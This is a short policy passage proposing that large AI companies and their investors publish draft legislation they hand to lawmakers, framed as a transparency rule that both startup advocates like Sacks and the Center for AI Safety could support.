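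Lobbying is the easiest subject for a joint rule because both sides already complain about it. A law could require large AI companies and their investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, to publish any draft bill or amendment they give to legislators. Sacks could then look for clauses that shut out startups, and the Center for AI Safety could look for clauses that remove safeguards. The two sides could agree that the public should see Anthropic's draft even if they disagreed about whether it was too strict or too weak.
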